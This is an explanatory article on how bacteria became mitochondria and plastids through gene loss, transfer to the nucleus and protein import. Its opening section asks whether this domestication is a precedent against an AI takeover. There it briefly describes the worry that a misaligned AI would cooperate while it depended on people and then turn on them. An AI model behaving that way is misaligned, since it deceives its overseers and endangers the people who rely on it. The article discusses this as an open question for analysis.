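# How bacteria became mitochondria and plastids, and whether their domestication is a precedent for AI

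## What are mitochondria and plastids, and where did they come from?

Mitochondria and plastids are organelles, which are specialised compartments inside cells. Almost every animal, plant, fungus and alga has mitochondria, which supply most of the chemical energy its cells run on. Plants and algae also have plastids, which include the green chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis in leaves. Both descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Biologists call an organism that lives inside the cells or body of another an endosymbiont, and the organism around it the host. Mitochondria and plastids are the classic examples of organelles that began as endosymbionts. The bacteria became organelles through a process called domestication, in which they lost most of their genes and the ability to live alone, while the host gained control over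 their supplies, activity and reproduction.

This history interests people outside biology because of an argument about artificial intelligence. A common worry is that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would cooperate with people while it needed them to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, and then turn on them. Mitochondria and plastids seem to be a precedent for the opposite outcome. Their bacterial ancestors depended on a stronger host, which absorbed and subordinated them, and they never broke free or overthrew it. One difference is that people design AI systems, whereas the hosts captured bacteria that already lived in the wild. How far the comparison holds also depends on how the host gained control, how complete that control is, and how often such associations end this way.

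### What the organelles do

A cell is the basic unit of life, a membrane with chemical reactions going on inside it. Its genome is its full set of DNA, and a gene is a stretch of that DNA with the instructions for one protein or one working molecule of RNA, which is chemically similar to DNA. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of mostly single-celled organisms, have no separate compartment for their DNA. Eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants, fungi, algae and amoebae, keep nearly all of their DNA in a nucleus. The nucleus is a membrane-enclosed organelle that contains the chromosomes and has pores that let selected molecules in and out, according to *Nucleus*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

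Each human cell has hundreds to thousands of mitochondria in the fluid around its nucleus, according to MedlinePlus' *Mitochondrial DNA*, a reference page of the US National Library of Medicine. They use oxygen and simple sugars to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the small molecule that powers most of the cell's reactions. Mitochondria also have other functions. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) compared the full sets of mitochondrial proteins from eight very different organisms and found only 13 protein families common to all eight. These include proteins that bring other proteins in from outside and proteins that assemble iron-sulfur clusters, small chemical parts that many enzymes need. The 13 families do not include the proteins that burn oxygen, because the gut parasite *Giardia* lacks them. Its shrunken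 mitochondrion has only 59 proteins. At least one single-celled eukaryote, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether.

Plastids similarly do more than photosynthesize. They also make fatty acids and other compounds that the rest of the cell uses, and Oborník (2022) argues in *Organellar Evolution* that this function makes them so hard to lose. A host that has lost its own pathway for making a compound needs the plastid even without photosynthesis. The malaria parasite, whose ancestors were photosynthetic, still has a plastid. The 2025 review *Plant plastids* notes that parasitic plants do too.

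### The evidence for bacterial ancestry

*Plant plastids* traces the idea to the botanist Schimper, who noticed more than 140 years ago how much plastids resemble cyanobacteria, the bacteria that release oxygen by photosynthesis. In the early twentieth century, Mereschkowsky developed a theory that plastids are endosymbiotic organisms, but most biologists dismissed it. Lynn Margulis, then publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived the case for both mitochondria and plastids in a 1967 paper, and the theory gained general acceptance from the 1970s.

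Some of the evidence is in the organelles themselves, which contain their own DNA and multiply by splitting in two, as bacteria do. Their outer membranes contain barrel-shaped proteins of a kind also found in the outer membranes of many bacteria, and the plastids of some algae and mosses still have a layer of peptidoglycan, the material of bacterial cell walls (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024, *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*).

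Gene sequences gave stronger evidence than resemblance, which could mislead. Every cell builds proteins with ribosomes, and every ribosome contains RNA whose genes biologists can compare across all of life. The ribosomal RNA genes of mitochondria group with those of bacteria. If mitochondria had formed from the host's own membranes, we would expect these genes to resemble those in the nucleus. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* (2025) recounts how biologists narrowed the ancestry to one class of bacteria, the alphaproteobacteria, using the mitochondrial genes of plants, which change slowly and so preserve old similarities. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, call this origin "indisputable", and no current model of how eukaryotes arose contradicts it, according to *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada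 proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026).

The host's identity is less settled. Tobiasson and colleagues built family trees for thousands of eukaryotic proteins and tested which group of bacteria or archaea was most likely to be each protein's nearest relative. In the 4,290 protein clusters with a clear enough signal, half of the total statistical weight fell on the Asgard archaea, a recently discovered group that includes the closest known archaeal relatives of eukaryotes. The alphaproteobacterial share was much smaller and, as expected, mostly involved energy production and iron-sulfur clusters. The simplest reading is that an Asgard archaeon, or a descendant that was already evolving into a eukaryote, took in the bacterium. But this does not easily explain why eukaryotic membranes consist of bacterial-type lipids, which archaea do not use. Either the host's lineage replaced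 its membrane lipids at some point, or, as some models propose, a bacterium first engulfed the archaeon and the ancestor of mitochondria arrived later.

Plastids descend from a cyanobacterium, but it is still unclear which branch of cyanobacteria it came from. Researchers can investigate this by comparing the surviving plastid genomes directly with those of cyanobacteria. Moore, Magnabosco and colleagues (2019), in *An Expanded Ribosomal Phylogeny of Cyanobacteria Supports a Deep Placement of Plastids*, describe two proposed positions, a late branch close to nitrogen-fixing species and an early one, and favour the early one. Pietluch, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores*, also favour the early branch. They compared 30 proteins across 108 cyanobacteria and plastid-bearing organisms, and their trees put plastids beside *Gloeomargarita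 lithophora*, a freshwater species.

The dates are much less certain than the ancestry. No branching point in a family tree marks when one cell entered another, so *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) uses gene duplications as indirect evidence. When a gene duplicates, its two copies begin to diverge, and a molecular clock can estimate when that happened by converting sequence differences into time, with the help of dated fossils. The paper estimates that the mitochondrial lineage split from other alphaproteobacteria 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago. Its genes began to duplicate soon after, including some for bringing proteins into mitochondria. Kay and colleagues infer that the symbiosis was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and they date the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes to between 1.80 and 1.67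 billion years ago.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that a newly arrived endosymbiont would have produced reactive oxygen compounds inside the host, which damage DNA and speed up mutation. A molecular clock could then overestimate how much time had passed. This objection applies to the dates for the host's own genes, and so to the claim that the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived, but not to the bacterium's ancestry.

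Pietluch and colleagues place the origin of plastids before 2.1 to 1.8 billion years ago, while Chen and colleagues place it 1.0 to 1.5 billion years ago. Published estimates for the early plant and algal lineages sometimes differ by more than a billion years. The older plastid date is also hard to reconcile with the timeline of Kay and colleagues. The host that took in the cyanobacterium was already a eukaryote, so it cannot be older than the common ancestor of eukaryotes, and Kay and colleagues' date range for that ancestor barely touches the older range for plastids. Despite this uncertainty, mitochondria came first, because the hosts of plastids already had them.

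### How much the bacteria lost

A bacterium's genome typically encodes thousands of proteins. The most gene-rich mitochondrial genomes, those of single-celled organisms called jakobids, encode about 66, and Sørensen and colleagues give 240 as the most for any plastid. Human mitochondrial DNA is about 16,500 base pairs long and has 37 genes. Thirteen of them encode proteins, all for making ATP, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that help to assemble those proteins. Oborník's counts of protein-coding genes show how far the reduction varies:

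| Organism | Organelle | Protein-coding genes in the organelle |
|---|---|---|
| *Andalucia godoyi* (a jakobid) | mitochondrion | 67 |
| Water lily | mitochondrion | 42 |
| Human | mitochondrion | 13 |
| Malaria parasite | mitochondrion | 3 |
| *Amoebophrya ceratii* (a parasitic dinoflagellate) | mitochondrion | 0 |
| *Porphyridium purpureum* (a red alga) | plastid | 224 |
| Thale cress | plastid | 85 |
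| *Toxoplasma gondii* (a parasite) | plastid | 29 |
| *Polytomella* (a colourless green alga) | plastid | 0 |

An organelle with a small genome can still be complex. The human mitochondrion contains more than a thousand different proteins, and genes in the nucleus encode about 99 per cent of them. The cell makes these proteins in the fluid outside the mitochondrion and then moves them in, a process called protein import. Some of the nuclear genes for these proteins came from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, but many others did not. The movement of genes from an endosymbiont or organelle into the host's nucleus is called endosymbiotic gene transfer.

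### Where an endosymbiont ends and an organelle begins

Many bacteria live inside the cells of other organisms as endosymbionts, but biologists call very few of them organelles. *What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) reviews attempts to define the difference. Cavalier-Smith and Lee proposed the most widely accepted test in 1985: an organelle is an endosymbiont that has transferred genes to the host's nucleus and imports the proteins they encode. Keeling and Archibald later described three kinds of integration between endosymbiont and host. Genetic integration covers gene transfer, gene loss and protein import. Cellular integration means that the endosymbiont divides in step with the host and passes reliably to both daughter cells. Metabolic integration means that each partner's chemistry fills gaps in the other's. They regarded all three as soft criteria and predicted that any boundary would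 remain somewhat ambiguous.

Real cases have borne them out. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a nitrogen-fixing body, the nitroplast, that divides in step with its host and imports hundreds of host proteins, but biologists have found no gene that moved from it to the nucleus. *Living together*, a 2026 review, accepts it as an organelle, but *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* (2025) calls it only "organelle-like". Some legumes send hundreds of kinds of small protein into rhizobia, the nitrogen-fixing bacteria found in the root nodules of plants such as peas and clover. These proteins are enough to stop the bacteria reproducing, but Sørensen and colleagues do not count rhizobia as organelles. Each generation of plants picks up its bacteria afresh from the soil, where the bacteria can still live without a plant, and no host gene has taken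 over an essential bacterial function.

Biologists disagree about when an endosymbiont becomes an organelle. Gruber would call the host and endosymbiont one species, and the endosymbiont an organelle, once the two can no longer breed or form new species separately. Oborník sees a continuum and thinks the word "organelle" reflects historical habit and has no solid biological meaning. Nowack calls an endosymbiont an organelle once it has lost genes of its own and so can't survive or multiply without imported proteins encoded in the host's nucleus. She also requires that it pass from parent to offspring and benefit the host. Her definition is probably the most useful for a question about control, because it requires the host to hold genes that the endosymbiont needs.

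The comparison with farm animals needs care for the same reason. Oborník likens a host that lives on its plastid's sugars to a farmer milking cows. Gruber replies that domesticated species can usually go wild again, as feral populations show, and that people could do without any one of them. A typical mitochondrion can't go back to living on its own, and its cell can't do without it.

### Transmission and levels of selection

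How an endosymbiont gets from one host to the next strongly affects how it treats them. In vertical transmission, offspring inherit it from a parent. Aphid mothers, for example, pass their young the bacterium *Buchnera*, which helps make the amino acids that are scarce in the aphids' diet of plant sap. Neither partner can survive alone. In horizontal transmission, the endosymbiont spreads between hosts by any other route. Young bobtail squid hatch without the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* and take it up from seawater, into which adult squid release large numbers every dawn. *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* (2018) describes this process and says there is no evidence that the bacteria come from a hatchling's own parents.

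The two routes favour different behaviour because natural selection acts both among the endosymbionts inside a host and among the hosts. Suppose an aphid has 100 bacteria, 10 of which belong to a variant that uses more of the aphid's food and divides faster. If the variant divides three times while the rest divide twice, there will be 80 of the variant and 360 of the others, and the variant's share will have risen from 10 to 18 per cent. Selection inside the aphid therefore favours the variant. But an aphid that loses food to its bacteria has fewer young, and if the bacteria can reach new hosts only through those young, selection among aphids works against the variant. That disadvantage would be much smaller if the variant could also spread to unrelated aphids. Perreau, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface*, expect strong selection for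 harmlessness where vertical transmission replaces horizontal as the main route.

Mitochondria pass mostly vertically, from parent to offspring, and people generally inherit them only from their mothers. But selection among them continues, because each cell holds many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and MedlinePlus notes that some copies can carry a mutation while others do not.

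## How did the bacteria's genes move to the host's nucleus, and why did some stay behind?

The host cell copies a gene in the nucleus together with its own chromosomes and switches it on and off with its own machinery, which gives it control that it doesn't have over a gene in an organelle. Each bacterial gene that moved to the nucleus, or that a nuclear gene made unnecessary, therefore left the endosymbiont less able to live by itself. Experiments suggest that genes moved more by accident than because the host took them. DNA leaks out of damaged organelles and a little of it ends up in the host's chromosomes, though the host's repair enzymes limit how much gets in.

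### Loss, transfer and replacement

Many of the missing genes were lost without ever moving to the nucleus. A bacterium living inside a cell needs fewer genes than a free-living one, and if the host already has a gene for some task, mutations can destroy the bacterium's version without harming either partner. Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024), in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, attribute the rapid early loss of many genes to this redundancy.

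Other genes did move to the host's nucleus. About 18 per cent of the nuclear genes of thale cress, some 4,500 genes, come from the ancestor of its plastids, according to *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome* (Sheppard and Timmis, 2009). Many of these genes encode proteins that work elsewhere in the cell rather than in the plastid. Endosymbiotic gene transfer therefore gave the host new genes for its own use as well as control over the plastid's genes.

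Some organelle genes that appear to have moved to the nucleus were instead replaced by nuclear genes with a different origin. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The mitochondria of jakobids still have genes for what is probably the original bacterial RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. In all other eukaryotes, a virus-like enzyme made from a nuclear gene does this work, so their mitochondria need a host protein to read the genes they have kept. The other example is a set of four bacterial genes for finishing cytochrome *c*, a protein that carries electrons during respiration. Eukaryotes have replaced this set with a single nuclear gene at least 17 separate times.

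Energy use may help to explain which genes moved to the nucleus and which stayed. A cell usually has one nucleus but many copies of its mitochondrial DNA, so moving a gene to the nucleus saves the energy needed to maintain all those copies. But the cell then has to spend energy importing the protein. Butenko and colleagues cite a comparison with a living alphaproteobacterium. On average, eukaryotes lost the genes this bacterium uses least, moved the ones it uses moderately, and kept the ones it uses most in their mitochondria. We would expect this pattern if importing a protein takes too much energy when the organelle needs it in bulk.

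### The steps of a successful transfer

The DNA must first escape from the organelle. It can do so when an organelle bursts or when the cell digests a defective one. *Molecular Poltergeists* (Hazkani-Covo, Zeller and Martin, 2010) describes a yeast mutant that digests its mitochondria unusually often, and more mitochondrial DNA reaches its nucleus. Freezing and thawing the cells, or growing them at the wrong temperature, has the same effect. How the DNA then enters the nucleus is less clear.

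Inside the nucleus, a fragment can join a chromosome at a double-strand break, where both strands of the DNA have snapped. Repair enzymes rejoin the broken ends and occasionally insert a stray piece of DNA between them. The organelles that did not burst still have their copies of the gene, so the cell now has it in both the nucleus and the organelles.

At this stage the new copy usually does nothing. It needs a promoter, a stretch of DNA where the cell's machinery starts reading a gene, and organelle promoters generally do not work in the nucleus. The fragment may land next to a nuclear promoter, or a later chromosome rearrangement may bring one beside it. To work in the organelle, the gene's protein usually also needs a targeting sequence, a segment that directs it there. Some transferred genes picked up the DNA for this segment from other nuclear genes. Some proteins may have needed little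 change. Butenko and colleagues found that a few ribosomal proteins still made from mitochondrial genes already contain segments that resemble targeting sequences.

Once the nuclear copy works, the cell can survive losing either copy. If a mutation disables the nuclear copy first, the transfer has failed and the organelle carries on as before, but if the organelle's copy fails first, the cell depends on the nuclear gene from then on. Thale cress is partway through this change. A nuclear counterpart has taken over from its plastid gene *RPS16*, and the plastid still copies its own version into RNA even though it no longer functions, as Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung (2026) explain in *Plastid genes in motion*. The last step would be for the plastid's DNA to lose the gene.

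### How often DNA reaches the nucleus

In 1990, the biologists Thorsness and Fox measured how often mitochondrial DNA escapes to the nucleus in baker's yeast. They used a strain that could not make uracil, a component of RNA, because one of its nuclear genes was broken. They put a working copy of that gene into the mitochondria on a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA. If the plasmid reached the nucleus, the cell could grow without added uracil. The plasmid reached the nucleus in about 2 in 100,000 cells per generation. Hazkani-Covo and colleagues point out that this figure measures escape to the nucleus, not insertion into a chromosome. The gene on the plasmid had its own promoter, so it could work in the nucleus without joining the host's DNA.

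Two later experiments on tobacco did detect insertion. Both teams put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin into the plastid's DNA, with a promoter suited to the nucleus, so that cells became resistant only if the gene moved to the nucleus. One team fertilised ordinary plants with pollen from the altered ones. Tobacco seedlings normally inherit their plastids from the mother, so a resistant seedling must have received the gene through the pollen's nucleus. The team found 16 resistant seedlings among about 250,000, or about 1 in 16,000 pollen grains. The other team grew pieces of leaf on kanamycin and found about one insertion per 5 million cells.

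At the pollen rate of 1 in 16,000, a million grains would carry about 60 new insertions. The true number is probably higher, because these screens miss every fragment that does not include the resistance gene, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020) note in *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution*. They also report a much lower rate for egg cells, about 1 in 273,000. The rate is probably higher in pollen because plastids and their DNA break down as pollen matures, which releases DNA into the cell.

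Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues investigated which step limits the rate of gene transfer in *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair* (2025). Tobacco has two main pathways for repairing double-strand breaks in DNA, and they bred plants that lacked one or the other. The plants' plastids contained a kanamycin resistance gene like the one in the earlier screens. The team kept 20,813 pieces of leaf, or about 1.04 billion cells, on kanamycin for some 120 days and then moved whatever grew to fresh kanamycin.

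Some of the new shoots soon lost their resistance. The team concluded that in these shoots the gene had reached the nucleus but had not joined a chromosome, so it disappeared as the cells divided. Mutant and normal plants produced about the same total number of shoots, stable and unstable, which suggests that their plastids were leaking DNA at the same rate. But more of the mutants' shoots were stable. When repair is slow, breaks in the DNA stay open longer, so a stray fragment has more chances to be inserted.

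Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues also used the mutants as pollen donors and screened 647,200 seedlings. Impaired repair raised transfer 5- to 20-fold in the male germline, the cells that give rise to pollen and sperm. At the top of that range, the million pollen grains would carry more than 1,200 insertions instead of about 60. Seedlings that lacked both repair pathways died, and the team thinks at least one pathway is necessary to insert the DNA. The same enzymes therefore seem to insert some organelle DNA into the chromosomes and keep most of it out.

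The earlier figure of 1 in 5 million came from a screen that lasted 60 days. In the leaf experiment, new insertions kept appearing at a steady rate for four months, so a longer screen would find more of them.

Mitochondrial DNA still moves into the nucleus in people too. Hazkani-Covo and colleagues count 40 insertions that arose in the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees, 12 of which only some people carry. Most seem harmless, but the researchers also list five that cause disease, including a 72-base-pair fragment that causes Pallister-Hall syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, by interrupting a gene.

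### Why few insertions become working genes

The tobacco screens made it unusually easy for a transferred gene to work, because the resistance gene came with a promoter suited to the nucleus and its protein did not have to return to the plastid. A natural plastid gene would arrive without a suitable promoter and usually without a targeting sequence. Most of the 60 insertions in a million pollen grains would therefore not be expressed.

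Much of the transferred DNA would not last, either. Sheppard and Timmis followed nine tobacco plants, each descended from a separate transfer in the pollen screens. When a plant with one stable copy of the resistance gene fertilises itself, three-quarters of its seedlings should be resistant. Four of the plants produced roughly that share. In another four, the share varied from one seed capsule to the next, and three of these had capsules with no resistant seedlings. In the ninth, only about half of the seedlings were resistant. DNA tests showed that plants had deleted the gene within a generation or two, rather than merely switching it off.

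More insertions are lost over longer periods. In rice, about 80 per cent of plastid insertions disappear within a million years, according to Zhang and colleagues. Cells also add chemical tags called methyl groups to many of the new sequences, which silence them and make some of their bases more likely to mutate. Zhong and colleagues describe this silencing as a second layer of protection for the nuclear genome, after DNA repair, but add that neither defence necessarily evolved for that purpose.

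A very small fraction of insertions become useful. Butenko and colleagues compared 86 eukaryotes and worked out how many times each mitochondrial gene had successfully moved to the nucleus. The most mobile, *atp1*, had moved at least 16 times in the history of eukaryotes, some genes had moved only once, and *rps1* had never moved. Most major lineages have hardly changed their set of mitochondrial genes in the last billion years. DNA leaks into the nucleus often enough to measure in a greenhouse, but working transfers are so rare that biologists have to infer most of them from family trees.

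### Why the movement runs mostly one way

A cell can survive when one organelle bursts if it has others, but it cannot survive the loss of its nucleus. This difference alone makes it easier for DNA to move from organelle to nucleus than in the other direction. Species with only one mitochondrion per cell should therefore have little mitochondrial DNA in their chromosomes, because a cell whose mitochondrion bursts has none left to pass on. Hazkani-Covo and colleagues found no mitochondrial fragments in the nucleus of one such species, the red alga *Cyanidioschyzon merolae*. Zhang and colleagues later found 327 base pairs of mitochondrial DNA there.

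Genes also move from the nucleus to the organelle, but very rarely. Some corals have a DNA-repair gene in their mitochondria that other animals' mitochondria lack. Butenko and colleagues count it as a transfer from the nucleus, whereas Veeraragavan and colleagues think a virus probably carried it in.

Successful transfers also accumulate, even if they are rare. A failed transfer leaves the organelle's gene intact, so another attempt can follow at any time. Once a transfer succeeds and the organelle loses its copy, only an equally improbable event could put it back.

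Another reason biologists often give is that genes decay in organelles, through a process called Muller's ratchet after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Suppose that five of 100 organelle genomes have no harmful mutations and the other 95 have at least one each. If the five happen to leave no descendants, the best remaining genomes have one mutation each. Two damaged genomes could produce an undamaged one by recombination, the exchange of segments between DNA molecules. Without recombination, the damage is almost impossible to undo, and chance can later eliminate the genomes with one mutation in the same way. Each such loss is one turn of the ratchet. Nuclear genes in sexual species recombine regularly and so largely avoid this decay.

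The argument works best for animals, whose mitochondrial DNA recombines little and mutates about ten times faster than their nuclear DNA. But Veeraragavan and colleagues note that mitochondrial DNA recombines in most other eukaryotes. Plants fit the argument even less well. Zhang and colleagues put the mutation rate of plant organelle DNA at about one change or fewer per thousand bases per million years, against about seven in the nucleus. A plant gene that moves to the nucleus therefore mutates faster there, yet plants have transferred many genes.

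Butenko and colleagues' deeper objection is that even where organelle DNA decays quickly, a new copy of a gene in the nucleus makes a cell no fitter than its neighbours today. The copy might spare the cell's distant descendants some damage, but natural selection can't favour it for that future benefit. The new copy may even be slightly worse than the old one. When researchers have moved mitochondrial genes to the nucleus of yeast, every strain they rescued this way still had some defect.

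Their alternative is the "burst-upon-drift" model. Selection would remove a slightly harmful transfer from a large population, but chance can spread it to every member of a very small one. If mitochondria are also mutating quickly, the original genes will keep breaking. Several genes could then move in quick succession before the population recovers and adapts to the new arrangement. If the model is right, a transfer could become permanent without having benefited the host. The model would also explain why lineages seem to have lost mitochondrial genes in bursts separated by long periods of stability. But those bursts are themselves the main evidence for the ancient population crashes, and Butenko and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also appear if intermediate lineages had died out or remained undiscovered.

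### Why some genes stayed

Nearly all mitochondria that use oxygen still have some genes, and so do nearly all plastids, even after more than a billion years of leakage to the nucleus. The remaining genes are also similar across lineages, which suggests that something about them makes them hard to move.

One explanation for why some genes stayed behind is that many of them encode hydrophobic proteins, which repel water and sit inside membranes. If the cell makes such a protein outside the mitochondrion, it may send the protein by mistake to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes that receives many of the cell's membrane proteins. The protein may also get stuck on its way into the mitochondrion.

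Researchers have tested this idea by moving mitochondrial genes to the nucleus. Butenko and colleagues report that nuclear versions of *atp6* and *atp8* have sometimes repaired defective mitochondria in human cells, while nuclear versions of *cox1*, *cox3*, *cob* and several others have failed. In yeast, *cox2* worked from the nucleus after researchers made its protein less hydrophobic. *cox1* and *cob* encode some of the most hydrophobic proteins, and almost every mitochondrial genome retains both genes. But many lineages also retain genes for ribosomal proteins that are not especially hydrophobic, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

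The other leading explanation is co-location for redox regulation, or CoRR, which the biochemist John Allen has developed since the 1990s. Redox reactions pass electrons from one molecule to another. Respiration and photosynthesis both pass electrons along a chain of proteins in a membrane. If one part of the chain is too slow, electrons can leak to oxygen, forming compounds that damage the cell. According to CoRR, an organelle keeps the genes for central parts of the chain because having them there lets it respond to such an imbalance locally.

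Allen (2026), in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*, imagines a cell whose 100 chloroplasts have lost all their genes to the nucleus. One chloroplast runs short of photosystem I, one of the two protein complexes that capture light. The cell can make more of the missing proteins, but it cannot deliver them only to the chloroplast that needs them. The other 99 receive more than they need and go out of balance. If each chloroplast has its own genes for these proteins, it can correct a shortage without disturbing the rest.

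Experiments show that chloroplasts regulate their genes this way. Chloroplasts isolated from peas changed which proteins they made when researchers added chemicals that donate or remove electrons, even though no nucleus was present. In mustard seedlings, light that mainly drives photosystem II switched on chloroplast genes for photosystem I, and light that mainly drives photosystem I switched them off, which in both cases restores the balance between the two photosystems.

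This regulation may not be why the genes stayed, since an organelle that kept its genes for some other reason could also have inherited or evolved ways to regulate them. The regulation may also affect fewer genes than the theory requires. Allen cites evidence that only one gene, *psbA*, responds to light in the mature chloroplasts of flowering plants, but he replies that chloroplasts may regulate their genes differently at earlier stages of growth. In mitochondria, researchers have not clearly identified the sensors that CoRR requires, according to Butenko and colleagues.

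Algae with a single chloroplast are another awkward case. Allen counts them in favour of CoRR because they too have kept chloroplast genes, but the delivery problem in his thought experiment doesn't arise when a cell has only one chloroplast. These algae are also poor evidence against CoRR, because a cell that would not survive the bursting of its only chloroplast has few chances to transfer genes to the nucleus.

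The gene *psbA* is also a problem for the rival hypothesis. It encodes a hydrophobic protein of photosystem II, and in nature the gene is always in the chloroplast. But Allen notes that researchers have engineered plants to make the protein from a nuclear gene, and the plants reportedly photosynthesised more efficiently. So hydrophobicity can't be an absolute barrier in this case.

Statistical comparisons suggest that both hypotheses are partly right. Veeraragavan and colleagues describe how their group analysed thousands of mitochondrial genomes to find properties that predict whether a gene stays or moves. One was hydrophobicity, and another was how central a protein's position is in its complex. They connect the second to CoRR because central parts help to control the assembly of the whole. A third was the proportion of the gene's DNA bases that are G or C. These two bases pair more tightly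 than the others, and the group speculates that this makes the gene more stable in the harsh conditions of a mitochondrion. In *Connecting Species-Specific Extents of Genome Reduction in Mitochondria and Plastids*, Giannakis, Richards and colleagues (2024) report that models of this kind account for 51 to 60 per cent of the variation in how readily organelles lose different genes.

It is harder to explain why some species have kept more genes than others. Giannakis and colleagues compared 205 species with gene counts for both organelles. Species with more mitochondrial genes than their relatives also tended to have more plastid genes, though one count explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the other. They found little sign that losing a particular gene from one organelle led to losing a particular gene from the other, so the likelier cause is some pressure that acts on both.

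The environment may help explain why some species keep more organelle genes than others. Veeraragavan and colleagues report that organisms in variable conditions, such as those that live in deserts or cannot move, tend to retain more of these genes, and that parasites living inside other organisms retain fewer. This fits CoRR, since a fast local response is more useful when demands keep changing. But Butenko and colleagues point out that many dinoflagellates and some green algae have very few mitochondrial genes despite living through daily cycles of light and dark, while *Blastocystis*, a parasite that lives without oxygen, has more than animals do.

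The genes for ribosomal proteins are the hardest for either hypothesis to explain. Allen argues against the hydrophobicity hypothesis on the grounds that no physical property is common to all the proteins made from chloroplast genes. He proposes instead that an organelle has to keep its protein-making machinery to use its other genes. This explains ribosomal RNA well, since no mitochondrial genome has lost the genes for it. But several lineages have moved or lost all their mitochondrial genes for ribosomal proteins, and their mitochondria still make proteins, so it explains those genes less well. Hydrophobicity and redox control probably explain why a small core of genes is so hard to move, and the history of each lineage may explain much of the rest.

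### Organelles without DNA, and a cell without the organelle

Both hypotheses predict that an organelle can lose its last genes once it stops running an electron transport chain. The shrunken mitochondria of *Giardia*, *Entamoeba* and *Trichomonas*, all parasites that live without oxygen, have no DNA, so all their proteins come from nuclear genes. The single-celled *Nyctotherus ovalis* also has mitochondria that work without oxygen, and they produce hydrogen, but they still have a genome, including genes for parts of the chain.

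A mitochondrion that used oxygen but had no DNA would be strong evidence against CoRR. Researchers have reported one in *Amoebophrya*, the parasite in which Oborník counts no mitochondrial genes. Butenko and colleagues think the report is probably an artefact, and Veeraragavan and colleagues call it debated. The colourless alga *Polytomella* has lost all its plastid DNA, but it no longer photosynthesizes, so it doesn't contradict Allen's prediction that no photosynthetic organelle will ever lose all its genes.

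*Monocercomonoides*, the eukaryote that appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether, also lives without oxygen. A host can therefore stop depending on the organelle, at least if it no longer needs oxygen to make ATP.

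## How do proteins made by the host get into the organelle?

After a gene has been copied to the nucleus, the organelle can safely lose its own copy only if the protein made by the host can get in. Protein complexes in the membranes of mitochondria and plastids import these proteins. The complexes also import proteins that the bacterium never had, which lets the host change what the organelle does.

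### One protein's route into a mitochondrion

Aldehyde dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down a toxic product of alcohol, is a good protein to follow because researchers often use it in import experiments. It works in the matrix, the space inside the mitochondrion's inner membrane, so it has to cross two membranes. A ribosome in the cytoplasm builds it as a chain of amino acids, beginning with the targeting sequence. Targeting sequences vary greatly in their amino acids, but they typically coil into a helix that has positive charges on one side and repels water on the other. About 60 per cent of imported mitochondrial proteins start with a targeting sequence that enzymes later cut off, according to *The role of the nucleus in the control of mitochondrial precursor proteins*.

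The chain has to stay largely unfolded to fit through the pores. Chaperones, proteins that control how other proteins fold, bind to it in the cytoplasm and keep it loose. *Regulation of cellular proteostasis via mitochondrial protein import* (Nguyen and Li, 2026) describes how the chaperones dock at Tom70, a protein on the mitochondrion's surface, while Tom20 and Tom22 recognise the targeting sequence. All three belong to the TOM complex (translocase of the outer membrane), whose channel is a barrel-shaped protein called Tom40.

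Agip, Ornelas and colleagues (2025), in *Structures of Chaetomium thermophilum TOM complexes with bound preproteins*, used an electron microscope to image this stage in TOM complexes from a heat-loving fungus. They saw what appeared to be the targeting sequence of aldehyde dehydrogenase at three separate places inside the barrel. *Dynamic disorder is crucial for mitochondrial protein import* interprets this as a sign that one protein can take several paths through the channel.

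On the far side of the outer membrane, the targeting sequence binds to another receptor, Tim50, which is part of the TIM23 complex, one of the translocases of the inner membrane. Respiration pumps positively charged hydrogen ions out of the matrix, leaving it negative, and the resulting voltage across the inner membrane pulls the positively charged targeting sequence inwards. Recent work in yeast suggests that the chain slides along the protein Tim17 alone, though biologists long thought that Tim17 and Tim23 formed a channel together. Tim17 also thins the membrane there, as *Topogenic sequence recognition at TIM complexes revealed by a stendomycin-bound structure* explains.

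After the voltage starts the protein's crossing, a motor pulls in the rest of the chain. The motor's main part is a chaperone inside the matrix, which grips the chain as it emerges and uses ATP to pull it. An enzyme called the mitochondrial processing peptidase then cuts off the targeting sequence, other enzymes digest it, and a second set of chaperones helps the protein fold. Import therefore uses the mitochondrion's own energy, and a mitochondrion that can't maintain its voltage can't bring in proteins by this route.

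### How plastids differ

A chloroplast imports 2,000 to 3,000 different proteins, according to *Functional Interaction Between Toc75 POTRA1 Domain and Tic22‐III in the Intermembrane Space*. These proteins also carry targeting sequences, and they cross the two membranes through the TOC and TIC complexes (translocons of the outer and inner chloroplast membranes). The TOC receptors, Toc159 and Toc34, help move the protein through the channel, Toc75, by splitting GTP, a molecule similar to ATP. Motors powered by ATP then help draw the protein inside, where another peptidase removes the targeting sequence.

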